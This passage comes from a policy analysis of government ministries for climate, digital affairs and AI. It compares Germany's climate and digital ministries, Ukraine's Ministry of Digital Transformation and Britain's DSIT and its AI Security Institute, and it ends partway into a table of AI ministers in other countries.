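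Of the four features, only central control made a significant difference by itself. That fits China's experience with environment bureaus that depended on the local governments they were supposed to police. It also suggests that a new ministry could help by taking over enforcement from scattered local offices. A climate ministry that only coordinates other ministries would leave all four scores unchanged. The study left out greenhouse gases, so its lessons for climate policy are indirect.

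### Germany's moving climate remit

Studies of climate ministries usually have to record only whether each country has one, which can hide a lot. Germany, for example, has moved responsibility for climate policy twice in less than four years.

| Period | Domestic climate policy | International climate policy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until December 2021 | Environment ministry | Environment ministry | Economy ministry |
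| December 2021 to May 2025 | Economy and climate ministry | Foreign ministry | Economy and climate ministry |
| Since May 2025 | Environment ministry | Environment ministry | Economy ministry |

The German government that took office in December 2021 wanted to integrate climate and economic policy. Critics warned that an economy ministry would ultimately put prosperity ahead of cutting emissions, Clean Energy Wire reported. The Greens also joined the government that month and took charge of the economy, foreign and environment ministries, so any change in emissions after 2021 could reflect the new ministry structure or the new party in charge.

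In February 2025 the German government's Expert Council on Climate Change concluded that the economy and climate ministry had not helped to resolve conflicts between climate policy and other priorities, because transport, agriculture and other ministries were still responsible for their own emissions. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany should revive ‘climate cabinet’ to resolve conflicts with other policy priorities* reports that the council wanted to bring back a committee of ministers that Chancellor Angela Merkel had set up in 2019, with a strong coordination unit in the chancellor's office. Diamond and Luthra similarly argue that an ordinary department cannot direct other departments.

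The council found that emissions had been falling faster. Much of the reduction came from the energy sector, which the economy and climate ministry controlled, while transport and buildings missed their targets. This is consistent with a ministry achieving most where it holds the powers itself, although a weak economy and the continuing shift away from coal also helped reduce emissions.

Germany also made other ministers less accountable for emissions while it had a climate ministry. Its climate law had set binding emission limits for each sector, so when a sector such as transport exceeded its limit, the minister in charge of it had to respond. In May 2024 the government changed the law to let sectors offset one another's excess emissions. *Pigou in the 21st Century* argues that sectoral targets fragment responsibility, but they also make it clear who has failed, which is easier to hide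 under a single national total.

On 6 May 2025 Germany's new chancellor issued a decree that returned climate policy to the environment ministry and created a digital ministry. The environment ministry took over domestic climate policy from the economy ministry and international climate policy from the foreign ministry, according to the German Federal Environment Ministry's *Climate action* (2025). Rebuilding the international side took longer, and the cabinet did not confirm the head of its new department until late August, according to Argus Media's *Germany sets up international climate policy department* (2025).

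Carsten Schneider, the environment minister, welcomed having a single ministry in the lead again. But Table.Media's *Why Germany's environment ministry is now solely responsible for climate action* (2025) argued that the change would strengthen the environment ministry while taking pressure off the others to meet climate targets. This is a serious objection to the focal-point explanation, because a transport minister has less reason to risk angering drivers if a colleague will answer for the national emissions total.

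The return also split climate policy from energy policy, which stayed with the economy ministry. Climate Action Tracker's *Germany*, an independent assessment of the country's climate policies, reports that the two ministries now take completely opposite positions in public. In July 2026 the government adopted a law to support about 9 gigawatts of new power capacity, which will probably come mostly from gas. Emissions from energy supply barely changed in 2025, after years in which their fall had accounted for much of the national decline. Climate Action Tracker also finds that the government has weakened policies across all sectors since 2025, so the new division of ministries is at most part of the explanation.

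It is not obvious how to classify Germany's climate ministries. Before December 2021, the environment ministry led on climate at home and abroad, but its name didn't mention the subject. A researcher who relied on names would conclude that Germany gained a climate ministry in 2021, while one who looked at functions might conclude that it had had one for years and then divided the work between two ministries. Both could record no change in May 2025, because Germany had a ministry responsible for climate policy before and after the decree, even though a different party now ran it and it no longer controlled energy.

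## Digital ministries in Germany and Ukraine

Germany created its first digital ministry in May 2025, through the same decree that moved climate policy between ministries. Ukraine has had one since 2019. Digital ministries are the ministries most similar to AI ministries, and Ukraine's already makes AI policy. Neither government created its ministry mainly to oversee technology firms, which is typical of digital ministries.

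### What digital ministries are for

The best available count comes from a survey of governments in the OECD's *Digital priorities, policies and governance* (2024). In 2023, a ministry or other body dedicated to digital affairs led the national digital strategy in 18 of 38 countries (47%), compared with 24% in 2016.

This count is only a rough guide to the number of digital ministries. Governments answered for themselves, and some of the 18 bodies may not be ministries. The list includes Germany, whose digital ministry opened two years later, presumably because its transport ministry then had "digital" in its name. Ukraine is missing because it wasn't in the survey. The list also leaves out countries such as Greece, where a digital body coordinates the strategy but the prime minister's office led its development. The number can also fall. Poland founded a digital ministry in 2015, dissolved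 it in 2020 and founded it again in 2023.

The survey gives a better idea of what governments want from digital policy. Their top priority in 2016, 2019 and 2023 was digital government, which means running the state's own services and systems well. Connectivity came second each time. All 27 national strategies that the OECD also examined covered digital government and digital security, but only 14 covered privacy and 10 covered consumer protection. Many of the limits on technology firms fall under those last two areas.

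These numbers suggest that governments seldom think of oversight as the digital ministry's main job. They don't prove that nobody oversees the firms, since a strategy can omit consumer protection when a consumer agency already handles it.

### Germany assembles a ministry

Chancellor Friedrich Merz chose a former business executive, Karsten Wildberger, to run the new Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation. Global Government Forum's *Germany establishes dedicated digital ministry to accelerate progress* (2025) quotes an announcement that Germany was "sending a clear signal" about its priorities. DW's *Tech-first ministry seeks to redefine German efficiency* (2025) reports that the country still uses fax machines and that Bitkom, the digital industry's association, ranked it 21st of 27 EU countries for digital progress.

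Germany's digital ministry (BMDS) calls itself a "ministry of implementation" that will manage all federal IT in *The Ministry*, its own account of its purpose. It took over functions from five ministries and the chancellor's office, including digital infrastructure and the digital economy. According to the Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's federal audit office, the transfer included part of the government's central IT provider, which had belonged to the finance ministry.

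Deutscher Bundestag's *Ein Jahr Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), a government answer to questions from Green members of parliament, lists the posts that moved:

| Previous home | Posts transferred by May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Interior ministry | 289.5 |
| Transport ministry | 128.6 |
| Economy ministry | 48 |
| Finance ministry | 41 |
| Justice ministry | 29 |
| Chancellor's office | 9.6 |

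The interior ministry supplied more than half of the total and still had 14 posts to hand over. At the end of April 2026, almost a year after the decree, 109 of the new ministry's posts were vacant. It had started running its own IT only a month earlier, and had relied until then on the ministries whose functions it took over. By White and Dunleavy's estimate, none of this is unusual for a ministry this new.

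The ministry's budget for 2026 was about €1.4 billion. Bitkom (2026) reports that the government's draft for 2027 raised the core budget by about 6%, and that more than €10.5 billion would be available for digital projects when money from a special fund is included. But other parts of the government still control most federal digital spending. *Strukturelle Defizite des Bundesministeriums für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (Naujok, 2026), a parliamentary question from the opposition AfD, cites a press analysis that puts the ministry's share at about 11%. The source is partisan, but the figure helps explain why the ministry needed some power over other ministries' spending.

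### A veto over other ministries' IT

Under Merz's decree, other ministries and the agencies below them need the digital ministry's approval for "essential" IT spending. The government counts a project as essential if it costs at least €500,000 a year, costs at least €3 million in total, or has strategic importance. Defence, the security services, the police and the tax administration are exempt.

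Most OECD countries have some process for checking digital projects before paying for them, according to the OECD's *Governing digital investment and capabilities to deliver at scale*. It is much rarer for one minister to be able to stop another's project.

Bundesrechnungshof's *Verwaltungsdigitalisierung* (2026) explains how the veto worked in its first full use, for the 2027 budget:

1. By 22 April 2026, ministries had to report their planned IT projects, mostly through a shared online tool.
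2. The digital ministry identified the projects that needed its approval. It could approve them, refuse them, or approve them with conditions or advice.
3. If it had not refused a project by 20 May, the project counted as approved.
4. The finance ministry considered only requests that the digital ministry had received and not refused.

The latest figures, which are provisional, date from 5 June 2026.

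| Decision | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved without conditions | 2,905 | 94.3% |
| Approved with conditions or advice | 157 | 5.1% |
| Refused | 19 | 0.6% |
| Total | 3,081 | 100% |

The auditors found that the refusal rate was low because the digital ministry could not check every project in time. The ministry could not tell them how many of the 2,905 projects had gone through unexamined. To finish in the 28 days available, its staff would have had to review 110 projects a day, including weekends. A low refusal rate could also mean that the veto works, because ministries might drop their weakest projects before submitting them.

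Earlier figures allow a very rough estimate of how many projects the ministry's reviewers actually examined. By the end of March, before the rush, they had looked at just over 200 and attached conditions or advice to more than 50, about a quarter. If they objected at the same rate later, 176 refusals and conditional approvals would mean they examined about 700 projects (176 ÷ 0.25), less than a quarter of the total. The true number could be higher, since the first projects may have been unusually contentious.

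The conditions are also weak. The online tool didn't require ministries to say whether a project met the approval criteria. The digital ministry often couldn't tell, so it approved those projects with conditions rather than block them. The 157 projects are worth about €920 million. There is no rule yet for how the digital ministry will check whether other ministries have met its conditions, or for what happens if they haven't.

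Some of the criteria may also work against the government's other plans. Germany is building the Deutschland-Stack, a shared set of digital components for federal, state and local government, and its standards favour European suppliers. But one of the two platforms that the digital ministry normally approves for building simple applications comes from a non-European company. The ministry had not finished checking whether either platform met the standards.

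The ministry told the auditors that it had never planned to check everything within 28 days. It said it had defined essential spending broadly to get an overview of federal IT, and that it would keep reviewing projects after the deadline and could still refuse them. The auditors doubt that the ministries' agreement on the veto allows this, and point out that a ministry has to be able to rely on money once it has been granted. They still consider the veto suitable in principle, and Bitkom calls it an effective lever if the ministry uses it properly. The government plans to evaluate the veto in 2028.

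In Biber's terms, the ministry has a regulator's power but has so far acted mostly as a lobbyist. Defining essential spending more narrowly would probably help more than being tougher, because reviewers could then read what they approve.

The veto provides oversight only of other public bodies. A software company may lose a government contract because of a refusal, but the veto has no effect on a social network that sells nothing to the government, or on a private employer that uses AI to screen job applicants.

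It is also hard to say whether the ministry has improved public services. For example, the government's modernisation plan aims to use AI to automate services within six months but does not specify which services or how many, so a single chatbot in one office would arguably meet the target.

### Another body enforces the AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on others according to their risk. The digital ministry drafted the German law for enforcing it, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung* (BMDS, 2025). But the main enforcer is the Bundesnetzagentur, an existing federal regulator that also oversees areas such as telecommunications and energy networks. It took on the role on 29 July, when the law came into force (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

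Germany's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) divides the rest of the work among bodies that already know the field. The financial regulator, BaFin, covers AI that banks and insurers use in regulated business. Existing safety authorities cover AI in many of the products they already check. The federal states supervise their own public bodies and the media.

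For high-risk AI in areas such as policing, border control and the courts, the law creates a three-member chamber made up of the Bundesnetzagentur's president and vice-presidents. The chamber may not take instructions from anyone. It must report to parliament every year, and its first report, covering 2026, is due by the end of March 2027.

The law makes an exception for federal tax authorities. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that one of their AI systems breaks the Act, it can use its enforcement powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two don't agree by a deadline, the case passes to the finance ministry, which is responsible for the tax authorities and so has the most reason to be lenient.

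The digital ministry plays a small part in enforcement. By law, it is responsible for reporting to the European Commission on the enforcement authorities' money and staff. It also shapes some rules for firms, since it leads on German law about cookies and the privacy of electronic communications. When the Green members asked how the ministry was working with other European governments to resist pressure against the EU's rules for online platforms, the one-sentence answer was that it uses suitable opportunities to express support for enforcing them.

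Germany has kept enforcement out of its digital ministry but has not completely separated enforcement from promotion. The Bundesnetzagentur also runs an advice desk and must set up a "sandbox", a controlled environment where companies, especially small ones, can test AI systems with a regulator's guidance. Its president describes the agency as an "enabler" as well as a guardian of basic rights. Deutscher Bundestag (2026) welcomed the law's aim of an innovation-friendly framework with little bureaucracy. Advice can prevent violations cheaply, so combining it with enforcement isn't necessarily bad. But advice is easier to count than prevented harm, and after four months the agency has no enforcement record to compare with its advisory work.

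### Ukraine puts the state in an app

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation opened in August 2019 and replaced a smaller e-government agency. Its first minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, described its task as building "a digital state". Its best-known result is Diia, an app and website that let people carry official documents, register a business and apply for public services. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine ranks 5th globally in digital public services development* reports that the app has almost 21 million users, a majority of Ukrainian adults.

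User counts can include people who installed an app once and forgot it, so surveys are more informative. In autumn 2025, the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that 59% of Ukrainians had used government e-services, up from 55% a year earlier, according to UNDP (2026). The other 38% had used none. The ministry helped initiate the survey but did not conduct it. Some services are still available only offline, according to Ukrinform's *Nearly 60% of Ukrainians use digital government services, most often through Diia*.

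Ukraine's international rankings show a larger change. A deputy minister quoted in Media Center Ukraine's *Ukraine jumps to 5th globally in digital public services ranking* (2026) said the country had risen from 102nd in the world for online services in 2018 to fifth. Ukraine also rose from 46th in 2022 to 30th in 2024 in the UN's overall e-government index.

The ministry probably deserves much of the credit, because it built the main product. But a pandemic and a full-scale invasion also gave millions of people a reason to avoid government offices, or left them unable to reach one. Nobody can know how far the old e-government agency would have got in the same years.

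In early 2025 the ministry added an AI centre to build AI tools for the state. Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026) reports these results:

- More than 200,000 people have used Diia.AI, an assistant that can complete a service as well as explain it. Someone who asks for an income certificate receives the document by email.
- A separate support assistant has helped more than a million people and resolves over 90% of inquiries, usually responding in about five seconds.

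These figures come from the ministry and measure volume and speed. They don't measure how often an answer was wrong, or how many cases were counted as resolved because the person gave up. The centre is also working on a national language model and tools for court staff. The OECD policy database entry *AI Centre of Excellence under the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine* (2025) lists work on 16 prototypes and some defence uses that remain confidential.

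### Who checks the builder?

The ministry's powers have grown along with its products. In April 2025, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation announced that it would be responsible for policy on robotics, AI and semiconductors (*Government expands Ministry of Digital powers*, 2025). The government resolution provides for financial support for companies in these fields, a platform to bring Ukrainian products to market quickly, requirements on technology suppliers, and a system to test and certify new technologies.

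The ministry therefore must both promote the technology and set limits on it, the combination that Carrigan linked to worse performance. It is also a large developer and buyer of that technology, so it might have to restrain some of its own systems.

If Diia.AI wrongly told thousands of displaced people that they did not qualify for a payment, the ministry would have good reasons to fix the fault quickly, including its reputation. It would have weaker reasons to publish the number of people affected, suspend a popular product or write a rule that would slow the next launch. Nixon made a similar argument for an independent EPA.

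Ukraine has outside bodies that could check the ministry's work, including a state auditor, a parliamentary human rights commissioner who supervises data protection, and courts that can hear complaints. But the OECD's entry on the AI centre, which describes its aims, products and delivery problems, names no outside body that tests the systems, and confidential defence uses are harder to check. War provides obvious reasons for secrecy and speed, but both make it more important that someone outside the ministry can see the failures.

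### Service rankings don't measure oversight

The rankings contain very little information about how well a ministry would supervise AI companies, even if it looks competent because it has risen almost a hundred places in one of them.

The United Nations' *E-Government Survey 2024* (2024) explains that the UN index is the average of three scores, for online services, telecommunications infrastructure and human capital. None of them measures inspections, penalties or limits on firms, so Ukraine's score would stay the same if it stopped supervising technology suppliers.

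The World Bank's *GovTech Maturity Index 2025* (2025) is broader, with 48 key indicators. It covers whether a country has a data protection authority, but a country can have one that doesn't enforce the law. Germany and Ukraine are both in its top group of 80 economies, but so are Belarus and Russia, which few people would consider models of independent oversight. Most of the data come from governments' own answers, and few governments could provide strong evidence of how much people used their systems.

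Germany and Ukraine also show that good digital services and independent oversight don't always go together. Germany has a poor reputation for digital services, but its AI law gives enforcement to a regulator outside the digital ministry and protects part of that regulator from instructions. Ukraine has excellent online services but keeps promotion, development and much of the rule-making in one ministry. The digital ministries don't fully explain this difference, because EU law requires Germany to appoint AI enforcers. Germany's arrangements may also work badly in practice.

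Useful indicators of oversight would include how many high-risk systems inspectors examined, how long complaints took to resolve and whether firms obeyed orders. Even these can mislead, as the EPA's hundreds of minor cases about lead pipe inventories showed, but they at least relate directly to oversight. The German chamber's first report could supply some of this information for public-sector AI.

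### Can a builder judge better?

Defenders of Ukraine's model can reply that a ministry that can build technology can judge it better. The OECD makes a mild version of this argument, suggesting that dedicated digital ministries can help policy makers understand new technologies. Someone who has run a chatbot for a million people knows that it can give fluent but wrong answers, and can tell which records would reveal the problem and when a supplier's explanation makes no sense. A lawyer who has only read the supplier's documentation may not know what to ask for.

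This is a good argument for employing engineers, and regulators that can't hire any will struggle, but it is a weaker argument for letting the builder make the final decision. Germany's law offers one way to separate technical advice from decisions. A centre at the Bundesnetzagentur gives other authorities technical help with complex AI cases on request. Ukraine could similarly let its ministry's engineers advise on certification while another body decides.

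An expert ministry also needs information and time to review projects. Germany's digital ministry presumably knows more about federal IT than any other ministry, yet it approved an unknown number of projects without looking at them.

A ministry that builds technology can also come to depend on its suppliers. Ukraine's ministry names Google, Meta, Nvidia, ElevenLabs and Deloitte as partners, and its AI centre reports late equipment deliveries as its main difficulty. A dispute with an important supplier could delay the ministry's own products, so its leaders might prefer not to pursue a problem that its engineers had found. A decision against its immediate interests, such as postponing a launch after a failed test or penalising one of those partners, would be better evidence that expertise had improved its judgement.

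## Britain's technology department, 2023 to 2026

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promoted technology, built some of it and wrote rules for it, as Ukraine's digital ministry does. It also ran a public laboratory for testing advanced AI. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak created DSIT on 7 February 2023, and Andy Burnham's new government abolished it in July 2026. In that time it left a record of its spending and some results.

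### A department that kept changing

Sunak formed DSIT from parts of the culture and business departments. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government sets up dedicated department for science and technology*, this gave Britain its first cabinet-level role covering all science and technology policy. Mann (2023) reported in *DCMS loses digital remit* that the culture department lost "digital" from its name. DSIT's first priorities mostly concerned research, broadband and growth, but Electronic Specifier's *Andy Burnham scraps DSIT in department shakeup* notes that they also included passing the Online Safety Bill, which set duties for social networks and other online services.

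DSIT soon gained more responsibilities. In July 2024 it took over the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds websites and apps for the state, from the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. In *Machinery of Government*, Starmer (2025) told Parliament in June 2025 that responsibility for public sector cyber security would also move from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, effective immediately. DSIT (2026), in a statement on its accountability arrangements, lists three more changes announced in 2025: the mergers of the space agency and the broadband agency into the department, and its new responsibility for severe space weather.

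In November 2025, DSIT's managers added "prioritisation" to the department's list of principal risks, warning that teams might work in isolation and make worse decisions. They still rated that risk red in March 2026, although they found no sign that it had harmed the department's work, according to the annual report that DSIT (2026) published on 14 July 2026. In the same report, DSIT's top official looked forward to the department maturing, but eight days later the government published the details of the department's abolition.

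### What it did about technology firms

The Online Safety Act is the best evidence that DSIT had a practical effect. The department led the policy, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue. Its codes on illegal content took effect in March 2025, and stronger protections for children followed that summer.

It is too early to say how much difference the Act has made. In Ofcom's survey in mid-2024, 68% of adults said they had come across potentially harmful content or behaviour online in the previous four weeks. A year later, 66% said so. The fall is small, and a survey of adults can't show whether children are safer. Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because Ofcom has added new kinds of content to the survey.

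DSIT handled advanced AI differently, through its AI Security Institute (AISI), which is a research organisation, not a regulator. AISI describes its work as testing leading AI systems before their release, informing policymakers and researching ways to make AI safer. It was originally called the AI Safety Institute. According to DSIT's *Performance report*, the new name reflects a focus on risks to national security.

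AISI has the staff that symbolic bodies lack. By DSIT's account, it had grown to more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Its software for testing AI is free for anyone to use, and DSIT calls it an international reference point. But AISI gets access to models through agreements with their developers. In Biber's terms it is a lobbyist, because it can't compel a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one.

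Taylor (2026) reports in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that AISI keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful systems, but is "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. A developer that disliked AISI's findings could presumably give it less access next time.

### Where the money went

DSIT spent £15,506 million in the 2025–26 financial year. The table shows its largest areas of spending and its two main regulators.

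| | £ million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research | 9,653 | 62.3% |
| Other science and research | 2,516 | 16.2% |
| UK Space Agency | 756 | 4.9% |
| Modernising government | 554 | 3.6% |
| Broadband agency | 498 | 3.2% |
| Ofcom | 34 | 0.2% |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator | 11 | 0.1% |

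AISI's money came from the research budget. In April 2025, DSIT (2025) set that budget at £13.9 billion, the widely reported figure, and gave AISI £66 million. By February 2026, DSIT (2026) had revised the figures to £13.6 billion and £69 million, so AISI received about £1 in every £200 of research money.

The table understates what the regulators spend, because they also keep the fees they collect. DSIT expected these to come to about £190 million for Ofcom and £100 million for the ICO. Adding the fees and AISI's budget gives a rough total for oversight:

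34 + 11 + 190 + 100 + 69 = £404 million

That is about 2.6% of the department's spending when the fees are included in both amounts. The figure partly overstates spending on online safety, because Ofcom also regulates broadcasters and phone companies. But it leaves out the DSIT officials who worked on online safety, which has no separate line in the department's budget tables.

An oversight share of 2.6% is weak evidence of budget capture by itself, because research grants cost much more than inspectors. If DSIT had halved its research budget, the share for oversight would have risen to about 4.5% without any extra inspectors. AISI's share is also much larger when compared only with other AI programmes. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government set aside £2 billion for its plan to develop and use AI, of which £240 million, or 12%, was for the institute.

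Changes in the budget are more revealing because they show what DSIT favoured when it had more money. DSIT's budget memorandum for 2026–27 gives the new figures (DSIT, 2026).

| £ million | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All DSIT research | 13,587 | 14,056 | +3.5% |
| AISI | 69 | 60 | −13% |
| Ofcom's fees | about 190 | about 231 | +22% |
| ICO's fees | about 100 | about 121 | +21% |

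In the same year, the unit responsible for the digital economy increased its investment spending by £150 million, mainly to buy computing power for AI research and stakes in British AI start-ups. That increase was two and a half times AISI's budget. The cut to AISI was not temporary. DSIT (2025) plans to give the institute £60 million a year until 2029–30 to "maintain current operations", while UKRI's budget rises from £9.2 billion to almost £10 billion. Inflation will reduce what AISI can buy with this money while the systems it tests become more capable.

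The evidence therefore suggests partial capture. AISI competed with research and industry for taxpayers' money and lost, while the regulators funded by fees grew much faster than the research budget. Fee funding seems to protect oversight from a ministry's other priorities, although some of Ofcom's increase may have paid for work unrelated to online safety.

### Where the functions went

The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, and press reports show how Burnham divided up the department.

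| Function | New home |
|---|---|
| AI strategy, use of AI in the public sector, AISI | Cabinet Office |
| Online safety, disinformation, telecoms, GDS | Culture department, which is "digital" again |
| Science, UKRI, the Sovereign AI Fund | Business department |

Burnham also created an AI Taskforce in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The Sovereign AI Fund, which backs British AI companies, went to the business department, according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*.

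This partly separates promotion from oversight, since AISI, which tests AI models, no longer shares a department with the fund that invests in AI companies. But AISI still works alongside people whose job is to promote AI. The Cabinet Office also has to get civil servants to use more AI, and according to the fact sheet, the taskforce is meant to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth.

The split also creates new overlaps. DSIT had been preparing legislation to make chatbots comply with the Online Safety Act. That work presumably now belongs to the culture department, while AISI, in the Cabinet Office, tests the models behind the same chatbots. Parliament has to adjust as well. In August the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had to write to three departments, rather than one, about the changes (*Correspondence from Chair to Cabinet Office*, 2026).

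Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in DSIT until 20 July, became Minister for Artificial Intelligence. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* reports that he attends cabinet and holds the post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department. He leads neither department; according to *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), Louise Haigh runs the Cabinet Office and Jonathan Reynolds runs the business department.

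Narayan attends cabinet but is not a full member, and Computer Weekly's *Digital downgrade* describes the position as a chair at the edge of the room. The government has gained an AI minister who can hear cabinet discussions, but it has lost a secretary of state for technology with a department and a budget. The loss probably matters more in a dispute over money, where Narayan will depend on Haigh or Reynolds to argue the case.

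### What reorganisations cost

The standard estimate of £15 million for creating a British department is less reliable than its wide use suggests. The Institute for Government (2019) says it covers upfront costs such as office space and IT for a medium-sized department. In *What does civil service reorganisation mean for taxpayers?*, the TaxPayers' Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes, traces the figure to a cost model from 2010, and prices have risen a lot since then. The Treasury provides no extra money for reorganisations, so officials also spend time looking for fairly small sums.

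The institute's estimate of lost productivity rests on an assumption that it calls conservative. A fifth of staff lose a fifth of their productivity for ten months, which amounts to this share of a year's pay bill:

0.2 × 0.2 × 10/12 ≈ 3.3%

A department that pays its staff £300 million a year would lose about £10 million. The best-known result of this method is £34 million, for a business department created in 2016, but Johnstone's article is inconsistent about what that figure covers. Its text gives £34 million as the productivity loss alone, while its headline gives that loss as £19 million, which comes to £34 million only when the £15 million is added.

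Actual costs vary widely. Creating the environment and farming department cost more than £30 million, according to Civil Service World's *Beef up select committees to prevent "disruptive" Whitehall rejigs*. Setting up the work and pensions department cost only £9 million, but aligning salaries there cost £140 million. Civil Service World also reports that merging the foreign and aid departments cost at least £24.7 million, and that turnover in one senior grade nearly doubled.

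Nobody has published a reliable figure for the cost of breaking up DSIT. The Liberal Democrats put the cost of Burnham's whole reorganisation at £60 million, and press reports attributed an estimate of £100 million to the Institute for Government, but the TaxPayers' Alliance struggled to find evidence for either. Even £100 million would be less than 1% of what DSIT spent in a year. Losing experienced staff could do more damage, especially at AISI, which competes with AI companies for the same people.

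Delay may be the biggest drawback of these reorganisations. In February 2025 DSIT passed the two-year minimum that the Institute for Government sets for seeing benefits, but GDS had joined only in July 2024, so the two years began again for much of the department. They ended in July 2026, the month DSIT closed. By the same rule, its successors will not show benefits before the summer of 2028. One peer objected in the House of Lords that "12 months is an eternity in AI", City AM reported.

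### For and against abolition

Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government makes the fullest case against abolition in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. She calls DSIT a rare example of a thought-through reorganisation. She concedes that it struggled at first to influence other departments, but argues that Burnham should have backed it more strongly. DSIT could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's own digital services. The new AI minister works in two departments, neither of which contains GDS or its unit for building AI tools.

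Wilson (2026), in *Breaking up the science department is a setback for Britain's AI ambitions*, likewise predicts that Burnham will regret spreading AI across four departments. Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s demise need not be a disaster* is more hopeful but argues that reorganisations tend to be a way to avoid hard policy decisions.

The government mainly argues that AI has outgrown a single department. Smith, a Labour peer, told critics that the scale of the changes "requires a strategic, whole-of-government approach from the centre", Computer Weekly reported. Diamond and Luthra's general rule and Brazil's experience of running its Amazon plan from the president's office both support the argument.

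There are also arguments for the other moves. *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, from the defence and security think tank RUSI, welcomes putting disinformation and media policy in one department because responsibility for them had been scattered. Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* points out that DSIT had a budget of £14 billion, compared with £4 billion for the business department, which now has more to spend on industrial strategy. That is good for industry, but it could leave less money for science with no obvious commercial use.

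The case for moving AI strategy to the centre is fairly strong, because DSIT couldn't direct other departments and the prime minister can. Dunlop's best reply is that GDS spent years in the Cabinet Office and still struggled to change how other departments worked. Being close to the prime minister evidently helps only while the prime minister is interested. The case for moving everything else is weaker. Online safety already had a law, a regulator and a responsible department, and didn't need the prime minister's daily attention.

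In *The Moving Ministry* (2026), Rainer Kattel, who studies innovation in government, offers a useful way to judge the changes. Kattel distinguishes institutional innovation, which builds an ability the state did not have, from institutional churn, which is change for its own sake. Kattel argues that public bodies need "agile stability". They must be free to experiment and change direction, but this depends on stable organisations that build expertise, routines and trust over years or decades. When reorganising is too easy, it can turn into a branding exercise.

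Kattel thinks Britain is especially prone to churn because a prime minister can close a department almost at will, while continental governments establish their ministries in law and may take years to change them. The difference is somewhat smaller than this suggests, since the German chancellor reorganised ministries by decree in May 2025. Closures also happen outside Britain. Eight of the 38 countries that created climate ministries after 2000 no longer had one in 2021.

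Much of the 2026 reorganisation looks like churn by Kattel's standard. Digital policy left the culture department in 2023 and went back in 2026. Public sector cyber security moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in June 2025 and, according to Computer Weekly, to the culture department 13 months later. Neither move gave the state a new ability. The AI Taskforce could turn out to be an innovation, because the prime minister's office had no such unit before. Much depends on whether AISI keeps its technical staff and whether ministers act on their findings.

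James Wilsdon, whom Kattel cites, argues that research depends less on how government is organised than on money, people and demand. The same is probably true of oversight. AISI's planned budget was flat before the move, and the move does not change that.

### AI in the prime minister's office

AISI appeared to have closer contact with the centre of government soon after the move. In September Jade Leung became both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A worrying test result should now reach the prime minister quickly. But an adviser who helps shape the government's strategy may find it harder to publish results that embarrass the government.

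More money for security followed in October. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised to support British AI firms and protect the country from threats. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counted £621 million of itemised funding, two-thirds of it for four security programmes. This is a clear change from DSIT's last budget, but much of the money pays for defences against cyberattacks rather than supervision of AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory. Their contribution may improve the laboratory, but it will make Britain more dependent on two companies whose models it needs to judge independently.

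Breese (2026) reported in October, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that the government was struggling to decide how far regulation should go and which risks it should address.

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out his principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Such a committee can settle disputes between ministers, which DSIT found difficult and Narayan could not do alone.

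Burnham also proposed a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that Britain would pursue when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, for companies to report incidents and for independent safety checks. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants international agreement on safeguards before a British AI bill, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home.

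This order is reasonable to argue for because the leading developers are American and Chinese, and a company that disliked a British law might release its models elsewhere first or stop sharing them with AISI. But the G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so an agreement could take years or turn out very vague. Meanwhile, a short British law could require developers to report serious incidents and give AISI access to their models before release. Without such a law, Britain will be asking other countries to accept independent checks that AISI can carry out only with the developers' consent.

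## AI ministries in the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and Albania

Britain's AI minister attends cabinet but has no department. AI ministers elsewhere have very different jobs, and one is a computer program. Kantipur's *यी हुन् एआई मन्त्री बनाउने देश* (2026) names five countries that had appointed an AI minister by July 2026: Britain, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Canada, Kazakhstan and Albania.

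### The list in December 2026

A government can give a minister a new title, rename an existing ministry, or build a new organisation with its own staff. A new title costs almost nothing. A new organisation is the most expensive option, and none of the countries in the table has built one.

| Country | Date | What the government did | Type |
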